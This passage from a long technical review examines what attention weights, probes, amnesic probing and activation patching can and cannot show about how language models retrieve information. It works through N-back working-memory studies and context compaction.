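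Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does without determining how well it retrieves information, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. Function words seldom contain the answer to a question, and pushing every head towards them could disturb heads that were working well. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the increase in weight only at a short distance, whereas the lack of benefit they report is for words 40 to 90 places back. A better test of whether attention limits retrieval would be to raise the weight on the necessary fact in a head that retrieves facts.

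### Comparison with human gaze

If people look at the words or image regions they need, similar attention weights in a model might suggest that it processes its input in a similar way. The evidence is mixed. Jain and Wallace mention work from 2016 in which attention weights matched human judgements of importance fairly well when people agreed about the explanation. In 2020 Sood and colleagues compared weights with the eye movements of people answering questions about film plots. A closer match was associated with better answers for two older kinds of network, but not for XLNet, a transformer and the best performer in the study. In 2022 Eberle and colleagues found that fine-tuning transformers on a task didn't bring their attention closer to the gaze of people doing that task.

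Even a close match between attention weights and human gaze would be weak evidence of what the model used. Gaze is only an outward sign of attention. In one study, many radiologists looked straight at a gorilla in a lung scan and didn't report it. A person may also look longer at a rare word because it is hard to read, whether or not it matters to the answer. A match with gaze makes an attention map look plausible to people, but it doesn't show that the model's answer depends on the highlighted words.

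### Attention to the right part of an image

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can also put attention weight on the right part of an image and still answer wrongly. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used images in which people had boxed the evidence for each answer. In the models' early layers, most attention went to the question text. In deeper layers, relatively more went to the image, where it concentrated on the boxed evidence. This happened in several model families, even when the answer was wrong. *Magnifying What Matters* found much the same for models that read text from images.

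The choice of layers mattered a great deal. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, averaging attention over all layers gave a random patch containing evidence more weight than a random patch without it about 57 percent of the time. The figure rose to 79 percent using only the 10 percent of layers that had best located the evidence in a separate set of examples.

Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the models often perceive the evidence but fail to use it. The attention weights support only part of that claim. If the question is about the total on a receipt, a head may put high weight on the bottom line because totals usually appear there, but still not transfer enough detail to distinguish a 3 from an 8. The model would then have located the number without reading it. Showing that it had read the number would require a probe that could recover the number from the activations.

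They also tried to improve the answers by darkening the parts of each image that had received little attention and asking again. The share of exactly correct answers rose in all eight models they tested, by 3.6 to 11.1 percentage points on average across four sets of questions. Simply telling the models to look at the visual evidence changed that share by less than one point either way. This shows that the regions left undarkened are useful, but it doesn't always show that the model had found them itself, because the researchers used a Qwen model's attention weights for four of the eight models. They could not extract those models' own weights because of technical problems.

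Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a cleaner case because the highlighting came from its own attention weights. Highlighting raised its accuracy from 73.4 to 78.4 percent, which removed about a fifth of its errors. The model may well have made some of those errors because it failed to use a region it had already located, but darkening the rest of the image also removes distractors.

### How a probe works

A probe tests more directly whether the activations contain a piece of information. To train one, a researcher runs the model on many prompts for which the right label is known and records the activation vector x at a chosen layer and position. A linear probe then gives each possible label k a score and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax:

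p(k | x) = exp(wₖ · x + bₖ) / Σₘ exp(wₘ · x + bₘ)

Training adjusts the probe's parameters, w and b, to make the correct labels more probable, while the language model stays fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on new prompts and compares its accuracy with that of guessing.

*Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, whose subtitle popularised the phrase "know but don't tell", used this method on two tasks. In one, the prompt listed 100 keys, each paired with a long random code, and the model had to give the code for a particular key. In the other, it had to answer a question from one of 30 documents. The study covered three open models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For every layer, the researchers trained a probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict the position of the right pair or document in the list. Guessing would succeed 1 percent of the time with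 the pairs and about 3 percent with the documents. The researchers trained each probe ten times from different starting points and tested it on pairs and documents not used in training.

For the pairs, the probes improved through the early layers and reached perfect accuracy at layer 13. When the right pair was in the middle of the list, it took more layers to locate. On both tasks, the best layer's probe was more accurate than the model's answers wherever the evidence was. Because the researchers measured the activation at the end of the prompt, the result also shows that information about the right pair had moved there from its place in the list.

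However, the probe predicts a code's position, while the model has to produce the code itself. The researchers acknowledge that a model might encode where the information is and still fail to turn it into an answer. The tasks also differ in difficulty, because the probe chooses among 100 positions while the model writes out a 128-bit code, or 32 hexadecimal digits. A model that located every pair correctly and copied each digit with 99 percent accuracy would get about 72 percent of the codes entirely right (0.99³² ≈ 0.72), so some of the gap between the two scores could come from copying errors. Karim and colleagues avoided this problem in the KEY1 experiment by having the probe predict the value, which the model also had to output.

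The researchers then extended the second task to as many as 50 documents. The model answered correctly less often from documents at positions where the probe peaked in a later layer. Perhaps a model that locates evidence late has too few layers left to use it. Alternatively, some positions may simply be harder, which would both delay the peak and cause more errors. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to make the information available earlier and check whether the answers improve.

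### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

A probe's accuracy can reflect what the probe has learned as well as what the model represents. In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* to measure this. Suppose a probe has to identify the part of speech of each word. In the control task, every word gets a random label, which stays the same each time the word appears. The labels have no linguistic pattern, so the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. *Selectivity* is the difference between the probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task. A probe that scored 97 percent on the real labels and 92 percent on the random ones would have a selectivity of 5 points, and its high score would be poor evidence that the model represents parts of speech.

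Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes had low selectivity on ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard. They also found that probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate but much less selective than probes on its second. Choosing the layer with the highest probe accuracy can therefore misidentify where the model represents a property.

In the experiment with 100 pairs, testing on new keys already rules out memorising which key goes with which position. A better control would be a probe trained to find the position of a key that the question didn't ask about. If it did as well at the last token as the probe for the key the question did ask about, the model would be carrying the positions of many pairs, and finding the right one wouldn't show that the model had selected it.

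Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it finds. In 2021 Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as verb tense couldn't help with the task. Probes could still recover the property. Much of this information came from the word vectors that the networks started with, rather than from training on the task. In artificial tasks, the networks encoded a property well above chance even when it varied at random and was unrelated to the right answer.

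The obvious next step is to remove the information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 with a method they called *amnesic probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property and then removed from each activation x the part that lies in the probe's direction w:

x′ = x − (w · x / w · w) w

For example, if x is (3, 1) and w is (1, 1), then w · x is 4 and w · w is 2. Subtracting 2 times w leaves x′ = (1, −1), and w · x′ is 0, so this probe can no longer be used to tell the activations apart. A probe using a different direction might still detect the property, so the researchers trained a new probe and repeated the process until no linear probe did better than chance. They then ran the rest of BERT on the altered activations and measured how well it predicted words.

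Removing any information usually does some damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They found that removing information about parts of speech harmed BERT's predictions much more than removing information about phrase boundaries, although probes could read both. Across the properties they tested, a probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much removing that property harmed BERT's predictions.

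Amnesic probing intervenes on the model, so unlike an ordinary probe, it can support the claim that the model relies on a property. But it removes only what a linear probe can find, and BERT might use the same information in a nonlinear form. Removing one property can also remove others that tend to occur with it. If removing the information that a word is a noun also removes much of what distinguishes objects from actions, a drop in accuracy may not be due to the loss of grammatical information.

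### Using probes to classify errors

*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) combines probes with tests of behaviour to find out why a vision-language model gave a wrong answer. The researchers asked four open models questions about pictures of celebrities, landmarks, plants, animals and other subjects. Answering required facts not visible in the image. They discarded questions that any of the models could answer from a blank picture.

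The researchers checked whether a model recognised the subject by asking four yes-or-no questions, one with the right name and three with wrong names. The model passed only if it answered "yes" to the first and "no" to the others. A model that always answered "yes" would fail, and one that answered at random would pass one time in 16. If the model recognised the subject but got the original question wrong, the researchers asked again with the name included, for example "What year was Tom Cruise born?" instead of "What year was this actor born?".

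On the plants and animals, the models failed to recognise the subject in 6 to 26 percent of cases, depending on the model. In another 13 to 21 percent, they recognised it but answered correctly only when the question named it. In 51 to 64 percent, they recognised it but still answered wrongly when the question named it. Most of the errors therefore occurred after the model had passed the recognition test, even though many might look as if it hadn't looked properly at the picture.

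Vo and colleagues then trained probes to predict these outcomes before the model had written anything. They scored the probes with a measure whose random-guessing baseline differs for each prediction. The table shows scores out of 100, averaged across the four models.

| What the probe had to predict | Random guessing | Best probe |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model recognises the subject | 74.5 | 86.7 |
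| Whether a failure to recognise it came from a degraded image | 31.4 | 97.0 |
| Whether the model answers correctly after recognising it | 29.6 | 62.7 |
| Whether naming the subject would correct a wrong answer | 49.8 | 53.5 |

The 97.0 is less impressive than it looks, because a probe could get a high score just by detecting damage to the images. The researchers made the degraded images by adding blur, noise and compression until the model no longer recognised the subject, whereas the other images in that comparison were undamaged. The last score is hardly better than guessing, so these probes can't reliably distinguish a fact the model lacks from one it fails to recall.

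The behavioural tests produce the classification, and the probes learn to predict it. Vo and colleagues warn that their categories are not causal diagnoses. A model might identify the moth in a picture and still represent it too vaguely to retrieve where it lives. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points when they used the predicted category to choose a remedy. In most cases, though, the largest share of the gain came from having GPT-5 supply relevant facts, which can help a model whether or not the diagnosis was right.

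### Which claims the measurements support

| Claim | Attention weights | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight claim | Measure it directly, for the heads, layers and positions named | Don't test it |
| Availability claim | Suggest a route for the information, but not what travelled along it | Support it, if the probe beats suitable controls |
| Reliance claim | Can help predict it after calibration against deletions | Suggest what to remove or change in order to test it |
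| Capacity claim | Don't establish it | Can help locate where performance breaks down |

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the information might be at another position or in a form that a linear probe can't decode. With attention weights, zero weight would be stronger evidence than high weight. Only attention heads move information between positions in a transformer, so if the weight were exactly zero on every route from a passage to the answer, the answer couldn't depend on that passage. But softmax never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero, and a token with a small weight can still contribute a lot if its value vector is large.

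To support a claim about capacity, researchers would have to repeat these measurements as the load increases. If a probe could still recover every item from a long list while the model's answers got worse, the items would still be in the model's activations, and the limit would more likely lie in selecting the right item or in the readout. If the probe failed too, the longer list might only have changed how the model represents the items. Researchers would have to rule this out, for instance by training a new probe on lists of that length.

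## The N-back test, from scores to mechanism

Researchers have applied almost every method described so far to one task, the N-back test. Psychologists have used it since 1958 to study *working memory*, which keeps a small amount of information available for the task at hand. A person compares each new letter with the one N places back, so she has to keep updating what she remembers. The invented letter task described earlier was a 2-back test.

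In this short example, N is 2.

| Trial | Letter | Letter two back | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | none | no match |
| 2 | t | none | no match |
| 3 | k | k | match |
| 4 | r | t | no match |
| 5 | t | k | no match, although "t" appeared three back |
| 6 | t | r | no match, although "t" appeared one back |

The fifth and sixth trials contain lures. People get worse at the test as N increases, and they wrongly answer "match" most often when there is a lure. Someone who makes this mistake has remembered the letter but confused its position.

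### From scores to a capacity limit

In *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, Gong, Wan and Wang (2024) gave the test to GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT. For each N from 1 to 3, they used 50 sequences of 24 letters, with eight matches in each. The model's sensitivity (d′) fell as N grew, to about 1 at 3-back. They had chosen a d′ of about 1 as the sign of a capacity limit, so they concluded that the model had a capacity of about 3, much like people, whose performance also tends to drop sharply at 3-back. The limit stayed at about 3 when they told the model after each answer whether it had been right, or asked it to explain its reasoning.

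The capacity is the value of N at which d′ crosses 1, which is a chosen threshold rather than a natural boundary. An unbiased observer with a d′ of 1 would still be right on 69 percent of trials, and another threshold would have given another capacity. The result is also not a count of items in memory, which is what Cowan's K is meant to be.

*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that six open models performed very differently on N-back than on other memory tests. On 3-back, the models were right 67 to 85 percent of the time, compared with roughly 75 percent for people. But they repeated lists of 50 digits almost perfectly, while people typically manage about seven. A model that could hold only three items couldn't do that, so the 3-back scores must reflect some other difficulty. Reversing the digits was much harder for the models, with accuracy on 15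 digits ranging from 0 to 83 percent.

Newer models show no such limit at the values of N that Gong and colleagues tested. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), Wang, Tomlin and colleagues gave ten memory tests to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. All nine scored close to perfect on every test, including 1-back to 3-back. The capacity of three therefore describes GPT-3.5's scores on one test and does not hold for language models in general.

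### Models that do a different task

A low score can also mean that a model has misunderstood the test. In the example above, a model that compared each letter with the one just before it would answer "match" only on the sixth trial. It would miss the real match and mistake a lure for one, even though it made each of its comparisons correctly.

In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) looked for such errors by asking models to name the letter N places back before judging whether it matched the current one. Each test began with a worked example of 24 letters. The table shows how often four of the eight models named the right letter.

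| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

The Qwen model did 1-back throughout, whatever the instructions were. Even with short practice sequences and a correction after every mistake, it didn't get two answers right in a row within ten attempts. Gemma began with the right task, but about halfway through a 2-back sequence, it became more likely to name the letter one back than the letter two back.

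Gemma's own errors contributed to the drift. When Hu and Lewis filled in its earlier answers with 1-back responses, it gave more 1-back responses afterwards. Filling in correct answers had a weaker effect. They place GPT-3.5 in the same group as Gemma, so GPT-3.5's low scores at 2-back and 3-back may not reflect a limit on memory.

Llama 3.1 70B did the right task, so it was tested up to 10-back. At that level, its accuracy in judging whether the current letter matched the letter 10 positions earlier was 71.92 percent. Accuracy rose to 84.75 percent when the prompt first gave worked examples of every level from 1-back to 10-back.

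Only the higher of Llama's two scores clearly beats simple fixed strategies. Both percentages are consistent with counting all 24 letters in each of the 50 sequences, including the first ten, which have no letter ten places back. Each sequence has eight matches, so a model that always answered "different" would score 66.7 percent, and one that answered "different" for the first ten letters and "identical" for the rest would score 75 percent.

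The probabilities Llama gave to different answers are better evidence that it understood the task. Hu and Lewis compared continuations that followed ten different rules, from 1-back to 10-back. For every N up to 9, Llama gave the highest probability to the continuation that followed the instructed rule.

But misunderstanding the task can't fully explain why larger values of N are harder. Without the extra examples, Llama's accuracy at naming the letter fell from 99 percent at 2-back to 57 percent at 10-back, even though it seemed to be doing the right task for most of that range.

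Models can also do the wrong task when the items are positions instead of letters. In *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5 models a grid containing an X, as either text or an image, and asked whether the X was in the same cell as N steps earlier. With images, the models did worse and seldom answered "match". Poor legibility probably wasn't the reason, because the vision-language model named the X's cell correctly more often from images than from text.

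The models might have had a strict criterion for answering "match". To check, Liang and colleagues used the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers as a graded measure of evidence. If a strict criterion were the problem, this measure would still separate matches from non-matches at some threshold. At 2-back and 3-back, it barely separated them at any threshold. It best indicated whether the X had been in the same cell one step earlier, whatever N the instructions gave.

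Larger grids made the task easier, as Gong and colleagues had already found with GPT-3.5. Positions repeat less often in a grid of 49 cells than in one of nine, which creates fewer lures. If the main problem were storing positions, a larger grid would probably make the task harder, because it has more positions to distinguish. In the 1-back task, Liang and colleagues found that recent repeats generally made non-matches harder to tell from matches, which suggests interference.

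### Two explanations of lure errors

*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that N-back doesn't directly test a language model's working memory, because the earlier letters stay in the context and the model can look back at them. A person who answers wrongly may have forgotten the letter, but a model's error must arise in finding the letter or in using it, since the letter is still in the context.

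Researchers have proposed an explanation of each kind. In what can be called the *wrong-item account*, attention is too imprecise, so it lands partly on letters next to the *target*, which is the letter N places back. In the *interference account*, attention lands on the target, but the content of other letters corrupts the answer. As the invented example illustrated, errors on lures can't show which account is correct.

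The wrong-item account comes from Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*. They trained small transformers, with one layer and one attention head, to do N-back. As training went on, the models put more attention weight on the position N places back, and their accuracy rose with it. Models trained on larger values of N were less accurate and spread their attention more widely. Gong and Zhang measured this spread as the total entropy of the attention weights:

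H = −Σᵢ Σⱼ a(i, j) log a(i, j)

The entropy is 0 if each letter's attention goes entirely to one position, and it is highest when the weight is spread evenly.

This evidence is only correlational. Attention weight and accuracy both improve as a model learns, so they could rise together without one causing the other. The decline was also much smaller in other designs, and most models with a second layer or more heads scored above 95 percent at every N tested. Gong and Zhang also warned against direct comparisons with pretrained language models.

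Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, argue for interference instead. They found that a two-layer transformer can learn working memory tasks perfectly, yet many pretrained models get worse as the memory load grows and are biased towards recent items. In their account, the models mix several items in overlapping representations and have to suppress the irrelevant ones to answer correctly. Performance improved when the researchers intervened to suppress information about the items' content.

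### Finding the heads that matter

In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) points out that the wrong-item account also predicts errors biased towards nearby items, and that average attention weights can't show where a model attended on the trials it got wrong. Gong therefore tested the two accounts against each other in 15 pretrained models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The prompt contained an instruction, three solved sequences and a test sequence in which the right answer followed every letter before the one being tested. Gong converted the model's preference for "match" over "no match" into a yes-or-no answer using a threshold set on separate sequences.

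The models showed the usual decline as N rose, with median d′ falling from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. At 2-back, they wrongly answered "match" on a median of 79 percent of trials with a lure next to the target, but on only 4 percent of other non-matches. They were mostly doing the right task, since a rule with a different N fitted their answers better in only 14 of 90 cases.

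These scores also show that defining capacity as the point where d′ drops to about 1 can be ambiguous. For Pythia-6.9B, d′ was 1.07 at 4-back, 1.08 at 5-back and 1.00 at 6-back, so its capacity could be four, five or six.

To find the attention heads that carry out the task, Gong used *activation patching*. This method runs the model on two prompts that differ only in the target letter, so that the right answer is "match" for one and "no match" for the other. The researcher then copies one head's output from the first run into the second and lets the rest of the model continue as usual. If the answer moves towards that of the first run, the head's output affects the answer. The size of the effect is the fraction of the original difference that the copied output restores:

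restored fraction = (m_patched − m_second) / (m_first − m_second)

Here m is the model's preference for "match". If m is 3 in the first run, −1 in the second and 1 after patching, the head restores half of the difference. At 2-back, the most important head on its own restored between 16 and 73 percent of the difference, depending on the model.

*Ablation* tests whether a model depends on a component by removing its contribution. Gong replaced the outputs of the ten most important heads with their averages over many trials, which removed anything specific to the current letters. This lowered d′ in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N, by a median of 0.93. Doing the same to ten random heads from the same layers had a median effect of zero.

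### Where attention goes on wrong answers

Gong then measured how much attention weight the five most important heads gave to the target's line in the prompt and to the lines just before and after it. Gong counted attention as on target if the target's line received at least as much weight as either neighbour.

Attention was off target in a median of 16 percent of the matches the models missed at 2-back, 7 percent at 3-back and 8 percent at 4-back. It was off target in 9 to 12 percent of the matches they recognised. The location of attention therefore hardly distinguishes misses from correct answers, which counts against the wrong-item account.

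To find out where these answers went wrong, Gong trained a classifier on correct trials to predict the answer from the heads' outputs. In 41 to 57 percent of misses, attention was on target, but the classifier already predicted the wrong answer from the heads' outputs. In another 27 to 43 percent, it predicted the right answer, which the later layers lost.

These figures are medians, and some models differ sharply. In Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, attention was off target in 68 percent of misses at 2-back and 51 percent at 3-back. Gong excluded GPT-2 Large from the medians because its top heads attended to none of the three lines. Larger models spread the task over more heads, so the five Gong measured may not show where the whole model gets its information. Still, the attention weights don't support the claim that the largest model usually found the target when it missed a match.

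The measure is also lenient. A set of heads that put 5 percent of their weight on the target and 4 percent on each neighbour would count as on target, even if most of their weight went elsewhere in the prompt.

By contrast, in 91 to 96 percent of wrong "match" answers caused by lures, a neighbouring line, typically the lure's, received more attention than the target. Taken alone, this is what the wrong-item account predicts.

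Gong interprets the heads as searching for earlier occurrences of the current letter, whether at the target position, as in a match, or elsewhere, as with a lure. Consistent with this, the heads were on target in only about 25 percent of the non-matches that the models answered correctly. On this view, attending to a lure is a normal part of the search, and the error is treating the lure as a match.

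This is plausible, but the wrong-item account is still strongest for the most characteristic error on this test. At 2-back, the models answered "match" to about four in five neighbouring lures but missed only about one real match in eight. It would help to know where attention went when the models correctly rejected a lure. If it went to the lure just as often, attending to the lure wouldn't by itself explain why they sometimes answered "match".

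### Position information that the answers barely reflect

To reject a lure, a model needs information about whether the matching letter was exactly N places back. Gong trained linear probes on the residual stream at the current letter to separate matches from lures. The table gives the median probability that a probe ranks a random match above a random lure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

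| | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own preference for "match" | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Best probe | 1.00 | 0.98 |

This measure doesn't depend on a threshold, so a bias toward answering "match" doesn't explain the models' low scores. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a score of 0.63 corresponds to a d′ of only about 0.5.

The probes were at chance on the input and did best in the middle layers, so the models had computed the information themselves. The information was usually present even when the models gave the wrong answer. Of the lures that the models had mistaken for matches, the probes correctly identified a median of 95 percent at 2-back and 86 percent at 3-back.

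The probes are strong evidence that the information is available in the model, but they don't show why it has so little effect on the answer. It might become available too late to influence where the heads attend, or later layers might fail to combine it with the heads' output. Gong places the bottleneck in readout, which fits the second possibility better.

### Sharpening attention and removing distractors

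If the models fail because their attention is too blurred, sharpening it should help. Gong tried this by dividing the attention scores of the top three heads by a *temperature*, τ, before applying softmax:

a(i, j) = exp(score(i, j) / τ) / Σₘ exp(score(i, m) / τ)

A temperature below 1 increases the largest weight and reduces the combined weight of the others. At a temperature of 0.67, for example, weights of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 become about 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05.

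To test the interference account, Gong removed information about which letters the distractors were. Averaging the activations for each of the 20 possible letters and subtracting the overall mean gives 20 vectors that span a space of 19 dimensions. For every earlier letter except the target, and at every layer, Gong removed half of the part of the activation h that lies in this space:

h′ = h − ½P(h − μ)

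Here μ is the overall mean and P is the projection onto the letter space. The method resembles amnesic probing, but it removes only half of the information and leaves the target unchanged.

| Intervention | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the top three heads (τ = 0.67) | +0.05 |
| Flatten the same heads (τ = 2) | −0.32 |
| Remove half of the distractors' letter information | +0.60 |
| Use a random space of the same size instead | −0.03 |
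| Remove the target's letter information instead | −1.54 |

Removing the distractors' letter information raised d′ in 42 of 43 cases. For Qwen2.5-14B at 3-back, d′ rose from 1.60 to 3.38, above its unaided score of 2.42 at 2-back. When Gong changed the temperature of every head at once, mild flattening gave the best result in 19 of 30 cases and sharpening in only two. Gong also tried Xiong and colleagues' method of removing a single direction from the activations, which raised d′ by a median of 0.11.

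Gong explains the results with a simple model of the decision. Let S be the difference that a real match makes to the model's preference for "match", and let β be the average push from distractors on matches minus their push on non-matches. The noise has two parts, σ_D from the distractors' letters and σ_z from everything else. Removing a fraction α of the distractors' content gives

d′ = [S + (1 − α)β] / √[(1 − α)²σ_D² + σ_z²]

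Lures make a "match" response to non-matches more likely, so β is negative. If S is 3, β is −1 and both noise terms are 1, d′ rises from 1.41 with no distractor content removed to 2.24 with half removed and 3 with all of it removed. Sharpening a head can reduce only the distractor content that comes through that head, and there is little of it if most of the head's weight is already on the target.

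The model is incomplete, since it predicts that removing everything would work best. In the experiment, removing everything raised d′ by a median of 0.46, less than removing half did.

The interventions are good evidence that blurred attention isn't the main problem, but weaker evidence against the broader idea that attention goes to the wrong item. Sharpening adds weight to whichever item already has the most. When a lure causes an error, that item is often the lure, so sharpening could make the error worse.

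Removing the distractors' letters should also help under either account. If a head reads the lure by mistake, the mistake does less harm once the lure no longer looks like the current letter. The intervention supports a reliance claim, because it shows that the answers depend causally on letters that should be irrelevant. It isn't a practical remedy, because the researcher has to know which letter is the target to leave it in place.

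The misses are better evidence for interference specifically, because in most of the models attention was usually on the target. For the lures, researchers could move the important heads' attention from the lure to the target and leave everything else unchanged. If the models still answered "match", attending to the wrong item wouldn't be the cause.

### One layer or two

Gong also trained 300 one-layer transformers like those that led to the wrong-item account. Their d′ fell from 2.67 at 1-back to 2.15 at 6-back.

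A model with one attention layer and no further processing can't detect a match by giving half of its attention to the current letter and half to the target, because its answer then depends on whether a sum of one number for each letter exceeds a threshold. If these numbers are u(k) and u(t), then 2u(k) and 2u(t) must both exceed the threshold for two k's and two t's to count as matches. But u(k) + u(t) lies halfway between them, so it exceeds the threshold too, and the model wrongly treats "k" and "t" as a match. When Gong fixed the attention on exactly the two relevant positions, d′ stayed within 0.07 of zero.

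The trained models used another strategy, changing how much they attended to the target when the letters matched. Every model gave a matching target more weight at 1-back, but only 18 percent did at 6-back, and the rest gave it less. The size of this change predicted d′ moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.62.

How sharply a model separated neighbouring positions didn't predict d′ (−0.05), so imprecise attention to position is a poor explanation of the decline even in these small models. Competition for attention weight may still contribute, because the decline flattened when Gong replaced softmax with a function that doesn't make the weights add up to 1.

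Adding a second layer and a residual stream removed the decline. The first layer can copy the target letter to the current position, and the second can compare the two letters directly. With learned position codes, these models had a d′ of 6.4 to 7.2 at every N from 1 to 6. Two-layer models that instead had a built-in preference for nearby letters failed at every N, with a d′ of 1.3 to 1.8.

A transformer therefore isn't necessarily limited to three letters, or even six. The pretrained models that Gong tested have between 6 and 48 layers, so their difficulty more likely comes from what they learned to compute than from a limit in their design.

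Gong's results come from one task with artificial letter sequences. They may not apply to models with more than 14 billion parameters, and the newer models that Wang and colleagues tested make few errors at 1-back to 3-back. Supplying the correct earlier answers also kept models from building on their own mistakes, which was part of the problem for Gemma. Some Qwen2.5 models showed a similar decline in a chat format, but Gong examined the internal mechanism only with the correct answers supplied.

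### Do the two findings about attention conflict?

In Gong's experiments, models usually attended to the right item even when they missed a match, and sharpening their attention barely helped. Liu found that attention weight on the evidence predicted how badly models did at retrieving a code from a prompt full of competing statements. The two sets of experiments measure different things, so their results need not conflict.

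Liu measured the total weight on the evidence, while Gong asked only whether the target had at least as much weight as its neighbours. If the target had a weight of 0.30 and its two neighbours had 0.10 each, Gong would count this as on target. But in Liu's experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B's performance began to deteriorate when the weight fell below about 0.35. The two studies also measured different heads. Liu chose the eight that gave the evidence the most weight in a short prompt, and Gong chose those whose outputs had the largest effect on the answer.

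The tasks also differ. The most damaging statements in Liu's prompts gave a different code for the noun in the question, so a head that matches on that noun would match all of them. With competing statements in the prompt, the average weight on the evidence fell from 0.51–0.77, depending on the model, to 0.17–0.31. The closest equivalent in N-back is a lure, where Gong also found that attention often went to the competing item.

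Flattening the attention of the top heads lowered d′, so Gong's results don't imply that attention weight is unimportant. Perhaps a model needs a certain amount of weight on the right item, and any more adds little. This would fit both Gong's results and the threshold Liu observed, but neither study tested it on the other's task.

It is also uncertain whether low attention weight caused the failures in Liu's experiment. The number of rival codes explained at most 4 percent of the variance in the loss beyond what the attention weight on the evidence explained. Liu takes this as a sign that rival codes raise the loss through their effect on attention. But the weight could instead be a sensitive measure of how strongly the rival codes compete, while the failures arise elsewhere in the model.

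The two studies disagree about what is likely to help. Liu expects methods that sharpen attention over long distances to work best when they stop the weight on the evidence from falling below the threshold. Gong expects more from keeping the content of other items out of the decision. Researchers could compare these remedies on Liu's task by raising the weight on the right code in one condition and suppressing the content of the competing codes in another. The prompt would have to make clear which code is right, because otherwise both interventions would give the model the answer.

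## Where the comparison of context with human working memory fails

A language model can look back at every letter in an N-back test. Researchers and AI companies still often describe models as having a working memory, but they disagree about what that memory is.

Some sources treat the context itself as a model's working memory. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for its Claude models, uses "working memory" for the text a model can refer to when it writes a response. Google Cloud's *Long context* compares the context to a person's short-term memory because both can hold only a limited amount. The comparison helps developers understand why a model can use what is in the current conversation but not what no longer fits.

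Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* uses the comparison with human working memory to explain why accuracy declines even before the context is full. It says that models have an "attention budget", much as people have limited working memory, and that every new token uses up some of it. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) argue instead that a model's working memory capacity is its ability to resist interference from outdated information, however long its context is.

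The budget metaphor fits only part of what a transformer does. Anthropic attributes the shortage to the number of pairs of tokens, which grows with the square of the text's length. If each token can attend to itself and every earlier token, 1,000 tokens form about 500,000 pairs and 2,000 tokens form about 2 million. But a standard transformer computes a score for every pair, so a longer text gets more computation, not a thinner share of a fixed amount. Tokens within each head do share a limited amount of attention weight, but not equally. Anthropic also notes that training data contains fewer long texts than short ones. If that causes the decline in performance on long texts, the problem is too little training on them rather than a limited budget.

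### What people and transformers keep

| | Human working memory | Context of a standard transformer |
|---|---|---|
| What it holds | Meaningful units, or "chunks" | Keys and values for every token, in every layer |
| How much | About four chunks | Everything up to a set limit, which is a million tokens for recent Claude models |
| Whether it fades | Yes, often within seconds, though psychologists dispute whether time or interference is the cause | No |
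| What keeps it active | Rehearsal and continued attention | Nothing further is necessary |
| How it is searched | By cues, which can also bring back similar items | Each head compares a query with every stored key |
| Whether it can discard items | Yes, partly on instruction | No, although the surrounding software can remove text |

The figure of four chunks for human working memory comes from Cowan's 2001 review. The amount of information in a chunk varies. Someone who knows some history can hold the twelve digits 149217761969 as three chunks, 1492, 1776 and 1969. So there is no way to convert four chunks into a number of tokens.

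A transformer computes a token's keys and values once and stores them. The stored numbers for "apple" stay the same however many tokens follow, because each position draws only on itself and earlier positions.

### Systems that compress or drop the context

Many current systems don't work like the standard transformer in the table. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one alternative. Some of the model's layers merge the stored keys and values of neighbouring tokens into fewer entries, then use only a selection of these for each new token. Other layers compress the text more heavily but use every entry. With a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model stores 10 percent as much as the earlier V3.2 and needs 27 percent as much computation per token. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), layers also share stored entries, and an early selection limits what some later layers can search.

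An attention layer that selects only some entries gives the rest a weight of exactly zero, which can't happen when softmax covers every token. If it selects none of a passage's entries, the model puts no weight on that passage in that layer.

The software around a model can also change what it has to work with. When a conversation approaches the context limit, *compaction* replaces much of it with a summary. According to Anthropic, its programming assistant, Claude Code, then continues with the summary and the five files it used most recently. OpenAI offers a version that replaces older material with an encrypted item people can't read. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced OpenAI's first model trained to work through repeated compaction. The model spent more than 24 hours on some tasks. Anthropic also lets developers clear old tool results while keeping a record that the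 model requested them.

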